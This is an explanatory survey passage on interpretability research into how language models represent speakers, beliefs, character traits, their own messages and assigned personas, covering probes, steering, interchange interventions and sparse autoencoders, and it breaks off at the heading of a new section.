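# How language models represent the human interaction they observe

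## What a language model receives from a conversation, and how researchers look inside it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Much of the text they process records people interacting, such as a user asking for help, characters in a story, or colleagues in an email thread. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, have begun to work out what a model computes about those people, including whether the numbers inside it represent who is speaking, what each person knows and feels, and what a speaker meant.

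A model's answers alone can't show how it represents a conversation, because it can reach a right answer in several ways. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that earlier work on theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others) relied mostly on behavioural tests, which don't identify the mechanism behind the answers. Most experiments on the mechanism date from 2025 and 2026.

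In a simple example, Ana, Ben and Carla expect a meeting at three o'clock. After Carla leaves the room, Ana tells Ben that the meeting has moved to four. Ben answers, "Carla is going to love that."

A reader has to remember that Ana brought the news and Ben made the remark. Both know that the meeting starts at four, but Carla presumably still believes it starts at three. No sentence states her belief, so the reader has to infer it from the order of events. Ben's words are cheerful, but he probably expects Carla to be annoyed, and he may be hinting that somebody ought to tell her. A model that has stored only the latest time can give the right start time but will be wrong about when Carla will turn up.

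### The conversation as tokens

Before the model processes a conversation, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model receives information about tone of voice, facial expressions and pauses only if somebody wrote them down.

The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of language models, describes how a chat template joins separate messages into a single token sequence. The template's designers have to decide how to represent the speaker and what to put between turns. Typically, a special token opens the turn, a word such as "user" or "assistant" names the role, and another special token ends the message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these markers as structural delimiters that have no meaning of their own and that the model learns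 to parse in training.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that different model families mark the same role with entirely different token sequences. Templates can also add text that nobody in the conversation wrote. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints two templates, only one of which silently inserts an instruction to be a helpful assistant. A finding about "the user's turn" is therefore based on somewhat different input in each family.

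If Ana is a user and the model plays the part of Ben, the markers tell the two speakers apart. If someone pastes the whole scene into a chat and asks about Carla, the model is an onlooker, and all three people appear in one user turn, separated only by names, quotation marks and verbs such as "tells". The two situations differ less than they seem to, because a researcher can write anything into the assistant's turns. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations to Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that it had never held, formatted as though it had.

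These models also process text from left to right, so the computation at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. While a model processes the words "Carla leaves the room", it can't use a question about Carla that comes later. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why models store information at earlier tokens in a form they can retrieve at later ones.

### Why predicting text rewards keeping track of people

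We can expect a model to track Carla's beliefs, even though nobody labels them in the training data, because what people say and do next depends on what they know, want and feel. A model that has registered what Carla missed can more easily predict what follows "Carla came back for the meeting at".

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, spells this argument out. He treats a body of text as the product of many writers. Each has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I that depends on them, and produces an utterance U that depends on the intention:

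(B, D) ~ p(B, D), then I ~ p(I | B, D), then U ~ p(U | I)

During training, a language model receives only the utterances, not the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them. These shape what comes next within any one document, so a network that estimates them from the words so far will predict the rest better than one that does not.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small LSTM, an older type of neural network, on the articles without labeling their author types. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the initial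 state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89 percent of the time.

He also recounts an experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training data contained no ratings, but the value of a single unit predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92 percent accuracy. Holding that unit at an extreme value also set the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

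These are old and small systems, and the encyclopedia was designed so that there was almost nothing worth inferring except the author's beliefs. The argument shows that tracking people helps a model predict text. It is an empirical question how far a given model has learned to do this, and whether it tracks both Carla and the story's author. Andreas claims only that models "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of what agents believe and want.

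### Layers, the residual stream and attention

Today's language models are transformers, which are built from dozens of stacked layers. This account follows *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

At every token position the model keeps a running vector of several thousand numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector h after layer ℓ is

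h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of attention in layer ℓ) + (output of the MLP in layer ℓ)

The MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so any information about Carla from earlier in the scene must reach the end through attention. The numbers the model computes at one layer for one token are called activations.

In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones by taking dot products, which are large when two vectors point the same way, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It then multiplies each value by its weight, adds them up, and writes the result into the current position. One can think of the query as a description of the information needed at the current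 position, the key as a label for the information available at an earlier position, and the value as the information itself. If the text continues "Carla came back for the meeting at", the query at "at" might match the key at "three" and retrieve the old time. Each layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel.

Most methods for studying activations assume that a property corresponds to a direction in this space of several thousand dimensions, and that moving along the direction increases or decreases the property. Some properties require a few directions together, which researchers call a subspace. Barez and colleagues regard the assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

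### Reading a property from the activations

To test whether a model represents the fact that Carla missed the news, a researcher can write several thousand short stories like the one above, in half of which the absent person hears the announcement after all. She runs each story through the model, saves the activations at the last token, and trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the absent person heard the announcement. A linear probe bases its prediction only on a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If the probe does well on stories not used in training, the property is decodable.

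Lampinen and colleagues closely followed this method to find a direction for factuality. They wrote yes/no questions with balanced answers and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" at each layer. They then fitted a logistic regression on 90 percent of the questions and held back the rest.

The probe's simplicity matters because a powerful classifier might infer the answer from information about the story in the activations, even if the model hadn't worked it out. One check is to train the same type of probe on random labels. The gap between the two accuracies measures how much of the score reflects the activations rather than the probe's capacity to memorise.

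The words alone may also reveal the answer. If the stories in which Carla misses the news all contain "leaves" and the others all contain "stays", a program that counts words will match the probe without tracking who knows what. Researchers can check for this by comparing the probe with a text-only baseline, which is a classifier trained on the words without the model's activations. A careful researcher would write both sets of stories with the same words in a different order, so that Carla leaves either before or after Ana speaks. Counting words then works no better than guessing.

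Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a scale. The floor is what simple features of the text already predict, the ceiling is the best that anyone could do from the full input, and the informative quantity is how far the probe climbs from one to the other:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The scale separates published results that looked alike. Probes that read the coordinates of places around the world from a model's activations recover 63 to 77 percent of the distance above the floor. For locations within New York City, the floor is 0.33 (where 1 is perfect prediction) and the published probes score 0.22 and 0.36, so borough names and street numbers could explain all of the probes' performance. Garg finds the same problem with probes for a user's age, gender and education. Garg's paper is a single-author preprint, but others can check the floors, which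 are computed from released inputs and labels. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses a stricter floor based on static word vectors, which encode which words each word usually appears near and don't change with the sentence.

When the floor is high, a probe's score leaves open whether the model represents the property. In the artificial encyclopedia, for example, if each token stands for one proposition and the two sets are equal in size and do not overlap, then checking which set the first five propositions come from identifies the author about 98 percent of the time, the same as the probe's score. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish a network that has inferred the author from one that merely retains the words. The claim that the network has inferred the author has to rest on the other half of the experiment, in which Andreas changed the internal state and the text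 changed with it.

### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if a probe can read it, and used if changing it changes what the model does. Information can be decodable without being used because what an early layer writes to the residual stream can remain there even if no later layer reads it. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on tasks where a linguistic property such as tense was no help. Probes recovered the property about as well from these models as from models that needed it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a language model had given the wrong answer, a linear probe on its final layer found the right answer 74 percent of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing. A model could similarly hold a readable trace of Carla's absence and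 still answer "four".

A weak probe result also doesn't prove that a part of the model is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Swapping activations in the middle layers changed the models' answers, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, the probes did well but swapping activations had no effect. The study doesn't establish whether language models show the same pattern when they process people.

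To show that a model uses the information a probe has found, researchers have to intervene. One way is to delete the direction the probe found and see whether the model performs worse. If it does, the deleted information probably mattered, but if it does not, the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

### Steering

Instead of deleting a direction, a researcher can push along it. Steering replaces the activations h at some layer with

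h′ = h + αv

where v is the chosen vector and α sets the strength. For the scene, v could be the average activation over stories in which Carla hears the news, minus the average over stories in which she does not. The researcher then runs the original story, adds v, and asks when Carla will turn up. If the answer moves from three to four, the direction has an influence on what the model attributes to her.

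This shows little more than that v influences the model's output. The stories in which Carla hears the news may differ in other ways, such as how many people are in the room at the end, and v will contain those differences. A vector that favours the most recently mentioned time would produce the same change. Asking about Ana's belief, or about a later event that Carla did witness, would help to rule this out. Barez and colleagues add that directions found on one set of texts often fail on another, and that an intervention may produce the desired output through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

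### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces part of the base's activations with the corresponding part of the source's. The replacement therefore comes from the model's own activations rather than a vector the researcher constructs. Many papers call this activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms, though some authors also use "patching" for other interventions.

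A well-chosen source makes the test much more informative. In the base, which is the original scene, Carla is away when the meeting moves from three to four, so the right answer to "When does Carla think the meeting starts?" is three. In the source, Carla stays in the room and the meeting moves from one to two, so the right answer is two. The researcher then copies the activations at one position and layer from the source into the base.

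If that spot holds the finished answer, the model will output "two". If it holds only the fact that Carla heard the announcement, the model should combine this fact with the times in the base story and output "four", an answer that follows from neither story alone. An accidental disturbance seems unlikely to produce that exact answer. Prakash and colleagues rely on effects of this kind.

The score is called interchange intervention accuracy. To compute it, the researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm (register who was present, then select the time that person last heard). *PLOT* (2026) defines the accuracy as the fraction of base and source pairs on which the model's output after the swap in its activations matches the algorithm's output after the swap in its variable. A score near 1 at some layers and near 0 at others also shows where in the model the information is.

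Two things limit what a high score means. First, researchers usually run the test on examples that the model gets right, as Prakash and colleagues did with 80 stories per experiment, so the score describes how the model succeeds but doesn't measure how often. Second, swapping whole vectors at a position is crude, so researchers often search for a subspace that carries only the variable they are testing. The more flexible that search is, the less a success proves. Barez and colleagues cite work in which sufficiently complex mappings matched an algorithm even to a network with random weights.

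### Sparse autoencoders

All of these tools start from a property that the researcher has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for properties that nobody has specified. It rests on the idea that a model packs many more features into its activations than there are dimensions, so that single numbers mean little by themselves. The autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, usually several times larger than the vector. Its training penalises two things, error in the reconstruction and the total strength of the active entries:

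loss = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here z lists how strongly each entry is active, D turns the list back into an activation vector, and λ sets the penalty for using entries.

If a researcher runs the autoencoder on the scene, she might find half a dozen entries active at the end of Ben's remark. To find out what one of them represents, she collects other passages that activate it strongly. If these are full of sarcastic praise, the entry may represent irony, and she can test this by steering the model along it.

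The labels are not fully reliable. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 percent of the dictionary entries may never activate. Training again from a different random start can produce different entries. A general entry can also fail to activate because a more specific one covers the same case, so an entry for annoyance might miss Carla's case if another entry covers annoyance about schedules. An inactive entry is therefore weak evidence that the model has not represented something.

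### Which models researchers can study this way

Steering and interchange interventions require access to a model's internals while it runs, so most researchers can use them only on models whose developers have published the weights. Prakash and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B (B stands for billion parameters), and Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with the 27B version of Gemma 3. Most models in this literature are smaller than the commercial systems at the frontier, and these four are all older. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 from inside Anthropic, the company that developed it, and outsiders cannot repeat their interventions on the same model.

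The experiments also use written text, much of it short and written for the experiments. It is uncertain how well their results carry over to larger models. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the view that different models learn similar algorithms, but much weaker support for the view that they encode information in the same form. Different models might therefore use the same strategy to track what Carla missed, but researchers would have to find the layer and direction that carry it in each model.

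## How a model keeps people and speakers apart

To infer what Carla knows, a model has to keep her apart from Ana and Ben. It has to represent that Carla left the room and Ana brought the news. If the activations recorded only that somebody left and somebody brought news, later layers could not determine who missed the news. Researchers call this the binding problem. In a standard example from vision, people can tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, although both pictures contain the same colours and shapes.

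### Ways to tie a fact to a person

A transformer keeps a separate vector at every token, so it can bind a person to a fact by storing information about both at the same token. In "Ana drinks tea. Ben drinks coffee", attention can copy information about Ben into the position of "coffee". When the model is later asked "What does Ben drink?", it forms a query that matches the key at "coffee" and retrieves the drink. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) calls this the lexical mechanism. Earlier work mostly described a positional mechanism, in which the model labels Ana and tea as the first group and Ben and coffee as the second, then uses Ben's group number to find his drink. The ordering IDs that Prakash and colleagues found in models reading stories about false beliefs are labels of this kind.

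The lexical mechanism can't answer "Who drinks coffee?" because "Ben" comes before "coffee", so the vector at "Ben" can't contain anything about the drink. For such questions, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger propose a reflexive mechanism, in which the model retrieves a pointer to the name and then uses it to fetch the name.

In all of these accounts, a single position carries facts about one person at a time. That is enough to look up Ben's drink, but it may not be enough to judge how Ben's remark relates to what Ana has just told him, which involves both of them at once. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) therefore tested in *Slot Machines* whether one position can hold information about two people.

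### A probe with several slots

Bogdan and Lindsey made 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as bravery, patience or honesty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote four sentences per character that imply the trait. For example, one character has never been good at poker because his face gives everything away. Bogdan and Lindsey ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and saved the residual stream at layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of every sentence, which gave 32 vectors per prompt.

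An ordinary linear probe has one direction per trait. But the model might encode "Alice is tall" one way while it processes the sentences about Alice and another way once the text has moved on to Bob, and a single direction would miss one of the two. The multi-slot probe therefore has K linear classifiers, called slots, that all predict the same 15 traits but can read different directions. A routing layer for each character determines how much each slot counts.

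To predict the trait of character e from the activations h at position t, the routing layer first turns the activations into K weights that add up to one:

α_(e,t) = softmax(R_eᵀ h_t)

Each slot k separately gives every trait a score:

z_(k,t) = W_kᵀ h_t

The probe then averages the slots' scores using the routing weights and converts the result into probabilities for the 15 traits:

p_(e,t) = softmax(Σ_k α_(e,t,k) z_(k,t))

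Suppose the position is the end of a sentence about Bob. To predict Bob's trait, his routing layer can put most of its weight on a slot that reads "the current person is cool". To predict Alice's trait from the same vector, her routing layer can put its weight on a slot that reads "the previous person was tall". Bogdan and Lindsey trained all the weights together on one task, predicting at every full stop the trait of everybody described so far, and did not assign these roles to the slots themselves. With eight characters, this makes 144 predictions per prompt. They held back a fifth of the prompts for testing.

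The percentages below are the share of all predictions that were correct on those held-back prompts.

| Slots in the probe | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 2 | 44.1 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.7 | 54.2 | 51.0 |
| 4 | 50.3 | 56.3 | 51.0 |

A probe with one slot must give the same answer for every character. If it always identified the current character's trait correctly, it would get 32 of the 144 predictions right, and lucky guesses on the rest would raise its accuracy to about 27 percent. A probe that also identified the previous character's trait would reach about 46 percent. The measured values for one and two slots are very close to these figures, so most of the information the model carries at a given position concerns the current and previous characters. The third slot adds less and mainly picks up the first character in the list,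 whose trait remains readable far into the text.

Bogdan and Lindsey used four slots in their main analysis and found that two had clear roles. The current-entity slot predicts a character's trait from the sentences about that character, and the prior-entity slot predicts it from the sentences about the next character. To check that the routing had not created this pattern, they also fitted an independent probe for every combination of position and character. They found the same pattern, with a lower overall accuracy of 50.3 percent.

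The two slots read different directions. Their weights correlate at only .11, so the vector for "the current person is brave" looks little like the vector for "the previous person was brave". Bogdan and Lindsey also tested whether one slot is a rotated copy of the other, in which case traits that are close together in one would be close together in both. They measured how similar each pair of traits is within each slot, and these similarities correlated at .34 between the slots. The prior-entity slot therefore arranges the traits somewhat differently, and the model seems to transform the information when it copies it forward.

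High accuracy on a character's own sentences is not very informative, since those sentences were written to reveal the trait and a text-only baseline could also do well. Accuracy on the next character's sentences is more informative, because nothing in Bob's description concerns Alice. If her trait can be read there, attention must have carried it over from earlier text.

### What the model uses each slot for

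To test whether the model uses the copy, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to lists of six characters, each described in one sentence such as "Alice is tall". The characters in their example are, in order, Zed, Alice, Bob (who is cool), Carol, David (who is brave) and Elaine. They ran 200 trials for each of four kinds of question.

One question was who came after Alice. If the vectors at Bob's sentence record that the previous person was Alice, attention could find Bob by matching that record. Transformers are known to do something similar with single words, using attention heads called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

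They tested this with an interchange intervention. In the source prompt, Alice and Carol swap places, so David comes after Alice. They then copied the activations for "Bob is cool" and "David is brave" from the source into the original. These two sentences have the same words in both prompts, so their activations differ only in the information they carry from earlier text, including who came before. The model's output shifted from "Bob" towards "David". Copying only the keys had a larger effect than copying only the values, which fits the idea that attention uses the record to locate the right position.

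Another question was whether any neighbours in the list have opposite traits. Here an interchange would have been uninformative, because activations from a list with a conflict might already contain the finished judgement that there is one. Bogdan and Lindsey steered instead. From 1,000 other lists they computed, for each trait x, the average activation at a trait word when the previous person had trait x. At the word "cool" they then added

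Δ = λ (v_prior(uncool) − v_prior(tall))

with λ set to 0.1, since stronger steering confused the model. This removes "the previous person is tall" and puts "the previous person is uncool" in its place, while leaving Bob as cool as before. The output moved towards "yes, there is a conflict", and reversing the vector moved it towards "no". It worked only when they added the vector to the input of the MLPs, and had no such effect on the keys and values. So the MLPs at Bob's position appear to combine his trait with Alice's. As a comparison they also steered Alice's own trait at her own position. This raised "yes" in both directions, which looks more like general damage than like a changed belief about Alice.

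Questions about a single person gave a different result. The model changed its answer to whether anyone in the list is tall when Bogdan and Lindsey replaced the activations at Alice's sentence. Replacing the activations at Bob's sentence, where a probe can also read Alice's trait, had virtually no effect. Both results were the same when the model had to complete "The tall character is named". In another experiment, they steered the prior-entity directions and had the model recite the whole list, and the list didn't change.

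A person's trait can be decoded from both their own sentence and the prior-entity slot. The model uses the copy in the slot to compare neighbours and to find who follows whom, but takes facts about that person from their own sentence. This is one of the cleanest experimental cases of a model not using decodable information for a particular purpose. Bogdan and Lindsey compare it to blindsight, in which people react to things they report not seeing, though they warn against over-anthropomorphizing.

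In these lists, though, Alice's own sentence is always available, so the model never has to use the copy to answer a factual question. The lack of an effect shows that the model uses the original rather than the copy when it has both, but it might still be able to use the copy if it had nothing else.

### "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food"

Bogdan and Lindsey then looked for sentences that take the better option away:

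"Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks."

If a sentence says that Alice prepares and Bob consumes food, while Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks, a human reader can tell without much effort that Bob prepares drinks. The sentence is awkward for a model that reads from left to right, because the object of the first two verbs appears only at "food". At that one position, the model has to tie food both to Alice's preparing and to Bob's consuming, without mixing the two up. At "drinks" it has to do the same with the roles exchanged. A model that has only registered Alice, Bob, preparing, consuming and food at the same position cannot determine who did what.

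The researchers built 100 variations of this pattern and asked about all four combinations of person and verb for each, making 400 prompts. The model had to give the object as its next word. Two other versions served as controls. One gave each fact its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). The other put the object first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), so that the model could store "food, prepared" at "Alice" and "food, consumed" at "Bob".

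Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance on the original sentences. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, also gave wrong answers regularly, and Bogdan and Lindsey list DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 among those that struggle. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two frontier models of late 2025, succeeded consistently. A score of up to 75 percent would not count as success, because a model could reach it by storing one of the two facts at each object and guessing the other. Most models were nearly perfect with separate sentences and did much better with the object first than on the original, so the grammar and vocabulary are not the problem.

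Nobody knows how the two successful models do it, and outsiders cannot run interchange interventions on them. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. The model might compress "Alice prepares" into a single vector, so that two such vectors can be stored together at "food". It might place "Alice" and "prepares" in the same slot and use the shared slot to link them. Or it might store one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop after it, which would avoid the difficulty.

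The weakness may also matter less in practice than in the test, where the models could not reason in writing before answering. A model that does reason in writing will often restate the sentence as two simple ones, so each fact has its own position.

### Slots in a dialogue

In a chat, the people a model has to keep apart include the user and the assistant. Bogdan and Lindsey repeated their probing experiment, this time with five slots, on conversations in which the user and assistant take turns describing characters. They did not find that the model has one place for what the user said and another for what it said itself.

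The current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again. On an assistant turn, the prior-entity slot holds the character the user has just described, and on the next user turn it holds the one the assistant described. Another slot holds characters that the current speaker described earlier. The model organises this information relative to whoever is speaking, much as "I" and "you" refer to different people when the speaker changes, and no slot belongs permanently to the user or the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar arrangement for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with separate vectors for the current speaker and the other speaker.

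Characters described by the user stayed readable somewhat longer than those described by the assistant, though Bogdan and Lindsey call the effect modest. They suspect that post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, teaches a model that its replies should depend more on the user's last message than the user's messages should depend on its last reply.

In another test, both parties described themselves ("Me: I wake at dawn without alarms") instead of an invented character. The accuracy and the slots stayed practically the same, and Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B didn't treat self-descriptions differently either. Qwen3-32B apparently stores "the user is calm" in the same way as "Victoria is calm".

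The slots beyond the first two differ between model families, and Qwen3-0.6B has none of them. The slot structure also breaks down when one turn describes several people, as often happens in ordinary conversation. For example, a single message could include Ana's news about the meeting, Ben's reply and Carla's absence.

### Whether a model marks its own messages

The model has no fixed "assistant" slot for characters' traits, but it may still register who wrote a message. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in 25 open models in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They placed the same short text in an Assistant, a User or a System message (a System message usually holds the operator's instructions). The texts were neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens without "I" or "you", so only the template's markers differed.

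For each text they measured the distances D between its three versions in activation space and computed

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

where A, U and S stand for the three roles. A small value means that the User and System versions lie close together while the Assistant version stands apart. They calculated the same ratio for the other two roles and counted a layer as marking the model's own messages if R_A was the smallest of the three in at least 80 percent of 75 held-back texts. Thirteen of the 25 models had such a mark beyond the first third of their layers. In Qwen3.8-27B all 64 layers had it.

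Li and colleagues then asked the models who had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models could recognise their own messages, some only after reasoning in writing. All seven were among the thirteen with the mark; the probability of this happening by chance is 0.004. The other six had the mark but did not use it to answer the question, which is a second case of information that can be decoded from a model but that the model does not use.

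To test whether the recognition depends on the mark, the researchers ran interchange interventions on six of the seven models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the Assistant version differs most from the User version. They then gave the Assistant message the User version's values along these directions and changed nothing else. The rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less in every case. The opposite edit also moved the answers as predicted, though the shift ranged from 9 to 126 percent of the original gap. Replacing values along eight random directions changed the rate by at most 0.15. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers at least 93 percent of the time, so the edits had not simply broken them.

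Li and colleagues added a number-guessing game. The model has to behave differently depending on who announced that they had picked the secret number, but nobody asks it who wrote the announcement. Five of the seven set-ups could play the game well enough to test. There too, the edits shifted the model's role only in the predicted direction.

The result depends partly on the template. In Qwen3.8-27B, the template adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues left this block out and the model answered without reasoning, the mark remained in only 9 of the 64 layers and the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning on, the mark remained in 51 layers. Two older Qwen models with the same architecture had no mark at all, so training must play a part. Li and colleagues conjecture that the mark develops when models train as agents that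 have to keep their own records apart from everything else, but they did not test this.

A model's internal representation of who is speaking can depend on a text's style as well as its turn markers. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports a direction in the model's activations that responds more strongly to text with the characteristics of chat-model output.

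### The character the model speaks as

The speaker in an assistant's turn can vary. A user can ask the model to answer as a teacher or a dog, or to write a story in which somebody else talks. The markers around the turn are the same in each case, so the model has to represent the difference between speakers in some other way.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped these characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions. They averaged the activations over the replies to get a vector for each role, then found the directions along which these vectors differ most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation.

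The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant are at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters are at the other. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the model's default character, which researchers call the Assistant, is only 0.03 from the nearer end. On the next nine directions, it is in the middle. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the Assistant, the models more often took on a full human or non-human identity. One model, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo when asked where it came from.

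A model's position on this axis can shift without any such instruction. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant when the user wanted help with code or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but barely predicted how far that reply moved from the previous one (R² of 0.10).

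A single axis can show how far a character is from the Assistant but not what the two have in common. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break the model's representations of characters into separate features. They generated 42,500 samples with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small version of Gemma 3. The model answered an emotional message as the Assistant in 7,500 samples and as one of four assigned characters in 30,000. The characters were Jamy the janitor, Jane the English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy. The other 5,000 samples were stories in which a character expresses an emotion.

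Danilov and colleagues examined layers 9, 17 and 22 of 34, at the tokens between the turns and at the words "you" and "I". Thousands of dictionary entries were active at these tokens. The researchers kept those that appeared regularly and distinguished between the settings, and that still did both when the instructions were reworded. They then steered the model along each remaining entry, had another model judge 72 outputs per entry, and discarded entries without a consistent effect. This left 108, 225 and 196 entries at the three layers. The table shows how many entries each pair of settings shares.

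| Entries shared by | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and assigned roles | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Assigned roles and story characters | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and story characters | 1 | 7 | 4 |

An assigned role shares much more with the Assistant than a story character does. Some entries push the model towards typical Assistant behaviour, such as offering help or reassuring the user. On average, these entries were active in 82 percent of the Assistant samples and 57 percent of the role samples, but in at most 2.2 percent of the stories. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in nearly every sample for the Assistant and all four characters, including the dog. Danilov and colleagues conclude that an assigned role is the Assistant's core with something added. The additions come mostly in the later layers, where entries such as "teacher" or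 "heavy sensory" distinguish the characters.

Danilov and colleagues also found two entries at layer 9 that behave like a switch between speaking as a character and speaking about one. One of these was active in all the stories, 4.3 percent of Assistant samples, 45 percent of the samples for Jane, and at least 97 percent of the samples for every other role. They call the state in which this entry is active Immersive Simulation Mode. Pushing against the entry made the model sound like an assistant trying to play someone. The state sometimes appeared with no role assigned, most often when the user expressed stress (23 percent of those samples) or anger (16 percent).

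Some of the similarity between the Assistant and the roles is built into the data, because many of their samples use the same user messages, with only a line such as "You are an English teacher" added. The stories come from different prompts. A story also has no user to reassure, so it is unsurprising that the reassurance entries are inactive there. The steering results are harder to explain this way. Most of the entries that bring out the Assistant's habits changed how assigned characters behaved but not how story characters did, and none of 150 random directions produced Assistant-like behaviour. Danilov and colleagues also repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B, with separately trained autoencoders, and found 45, 27 and 34 entries shared by the Assistant and the roles, compared with 0, 2 and 4 shared by the Assistant and the stories.

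### When the model plays the user

The user's role is especially hard for an assistant model to play. Developers increasingly test chatbots on simulated users, which are language models told to behave like a customer or a student. They tend to be too helpful, writing long, orderly messages and rarely giving up, so the chatbot looks better than it is.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the cause in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B. They took 720 real dialogues, 30 from each of 24 types, and had the model reflect on every dialogue twice, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They recorded the activations at the first token of each reflection and averaged the differences:

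v = mean over dialogues of (h_user − h_assistant)

Both reflections concern the same dialogue, so its topic should largely cancel out. The vector may then be the model's representation of the user's role.

To test it, they had the model write a request for each of 100 goals while steering it along v. A judge model, checked against human ratings, scored each request from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled a real user's message. Steering at layer 11 raised the score from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. For the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture, the model steered along v wrote a short plea for help. When steered in the opposite direction, it wrote a paragraph about checking the inventory against the included diagram.

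Steering also made the model more likely to predict that a user would give up. Jeong and colleagues gave it 735 real dialogues of eight turns each and asked after every turn whether the user would now quit. The share of dialogues in which it predicted quitting rose from 48 to 67 percent at the strongest setting, but it rarely identified the right turn. Exact predictions rose from 4.4 percent to a peak of 5.9 at moderate strength, then fell back to 4.4 because the strongly steered model often predicted quitting right away. The vector made the model predict quitting more often without making it any better at recognising what drives a person to quit.

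Jeong and colleagues also computed directions for 20 assistant traits. Most, including cooperative, accommodating and rational, pointed away from the user vector, which agrees with the steering results. The opposition was modest, though, so "user" is more than the reverse of "assistant".

A maths-tutoring test showed the vector's limits more clearly. Real students expressed doubt in 34 percent of their messages and made mistakes in 10 percent, compared with 57 and 25 percent for the strongly steered model. When Jeong and colleagues also gave the model a profile of a particular student to imitate, strong steering tended to obscure that student's individual features. The vector seems to capture a generic user who is brief, informal and easily discouraged, rather than the particular person in the conversation, with their own knowledge and manner.

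## How a model works out what a character believes

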